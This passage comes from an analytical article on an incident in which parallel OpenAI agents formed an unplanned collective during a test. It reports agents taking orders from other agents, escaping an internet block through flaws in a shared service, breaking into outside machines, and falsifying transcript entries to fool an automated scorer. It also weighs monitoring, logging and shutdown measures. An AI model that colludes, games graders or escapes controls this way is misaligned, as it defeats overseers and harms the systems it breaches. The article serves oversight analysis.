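The agents corrected some other mistakes quickly. When one agent predicted the next time their computers would restart, others saw the prediction fail and reported this to the board. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer and normally couldn't report what happened next. This suggests a flat group can correct a mistaken belief when its members can easily test it, but may act on an untested one for days.

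Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with shared errors in their investigation. They had more material than they could read, so they used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, often in several layers. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their account of individual agents' reasoning therefore deserves some caution. The investigation also shows that even a review after the event may depend on the kind of hierarchy that can hide problems.

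### What the case shows about supervised groups

The incident shows that parallel agents can become a collective without anyone intending it. A company may work out how many independent agents one person can supervise, then find that the agents are no longer independent. Even without a messaging tool, agents can communicate if they can all write to the same place.

It also shows that agents may accept instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. OpenAI thinks this kind of collaboration grew out of training in which agents had permission to work together. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply during training. This fits Brown's account, and it means that habits an agent has already learned may work against its assigned role.

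But the case can't show how a well-supervised hierarchy would have performed, because there wasn't one. OpenAI had not put a coordinating agent in charge or switched on the software that monitors agents' written reasoning. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

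These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own later tests, agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. Outsiders can't easily check this. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that OpenAI chose the period the independent investigators examined and supplied the data they relied on.

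### What would make roles binding

Permissions can enforce a role, as they do in Mozi, but they have to cover everything an agent can reach indirectly. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct access to the internet, but they got out through the shared service, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI now plans several separate barriers, so that one flaw isn't enough to get out. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten would both fail one time in a hundred, but only if their failures are independent. The second barrier adds little if both rely on the same service or password.

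Roles also require a way to tell which agent is giving an order. Any agent could post under any name on the message board, and one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could confirm the sender. However, at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. In a designed hierarchy, the company's software could issue identities and reject orders from agents without the authority to give them, so an agent could not gain authority by posting "GO".

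Recording communication would help only if it also covered unapproved channels, such as the board and the other places where some agents exchanged files. The agents must also be unable to alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer and not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a supervisor should be able to tell which is accurate.

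Someone or something also has to read the record in time. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the monitors. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Reading an agent's written reasoning is probably one such technique, since it works only while that reasoning reveals what the agent will do.

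Agents that notice wrongdoing need somewhere to report it. A company could give every agent a direct line to a person outside the chain of command, so that a serious warning would have to get through one report instead of three. This would probably also cause false alarms. The company would also have to train agents to use the line, since some of OpenAI's agents thought reporting was not their job.

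The last requirement is the power to stop the whole group. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, a new message board appeared within about a day, so a stop achieves little if the cause is still there at the restart. Stopping everything also takes time and requires the company to know which agents are running. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and it found and shut down another version on 29 July.

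OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from first running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. A pause within 30 minutes could therefore have prevented most of the damage if an alert had reached someone at the start.
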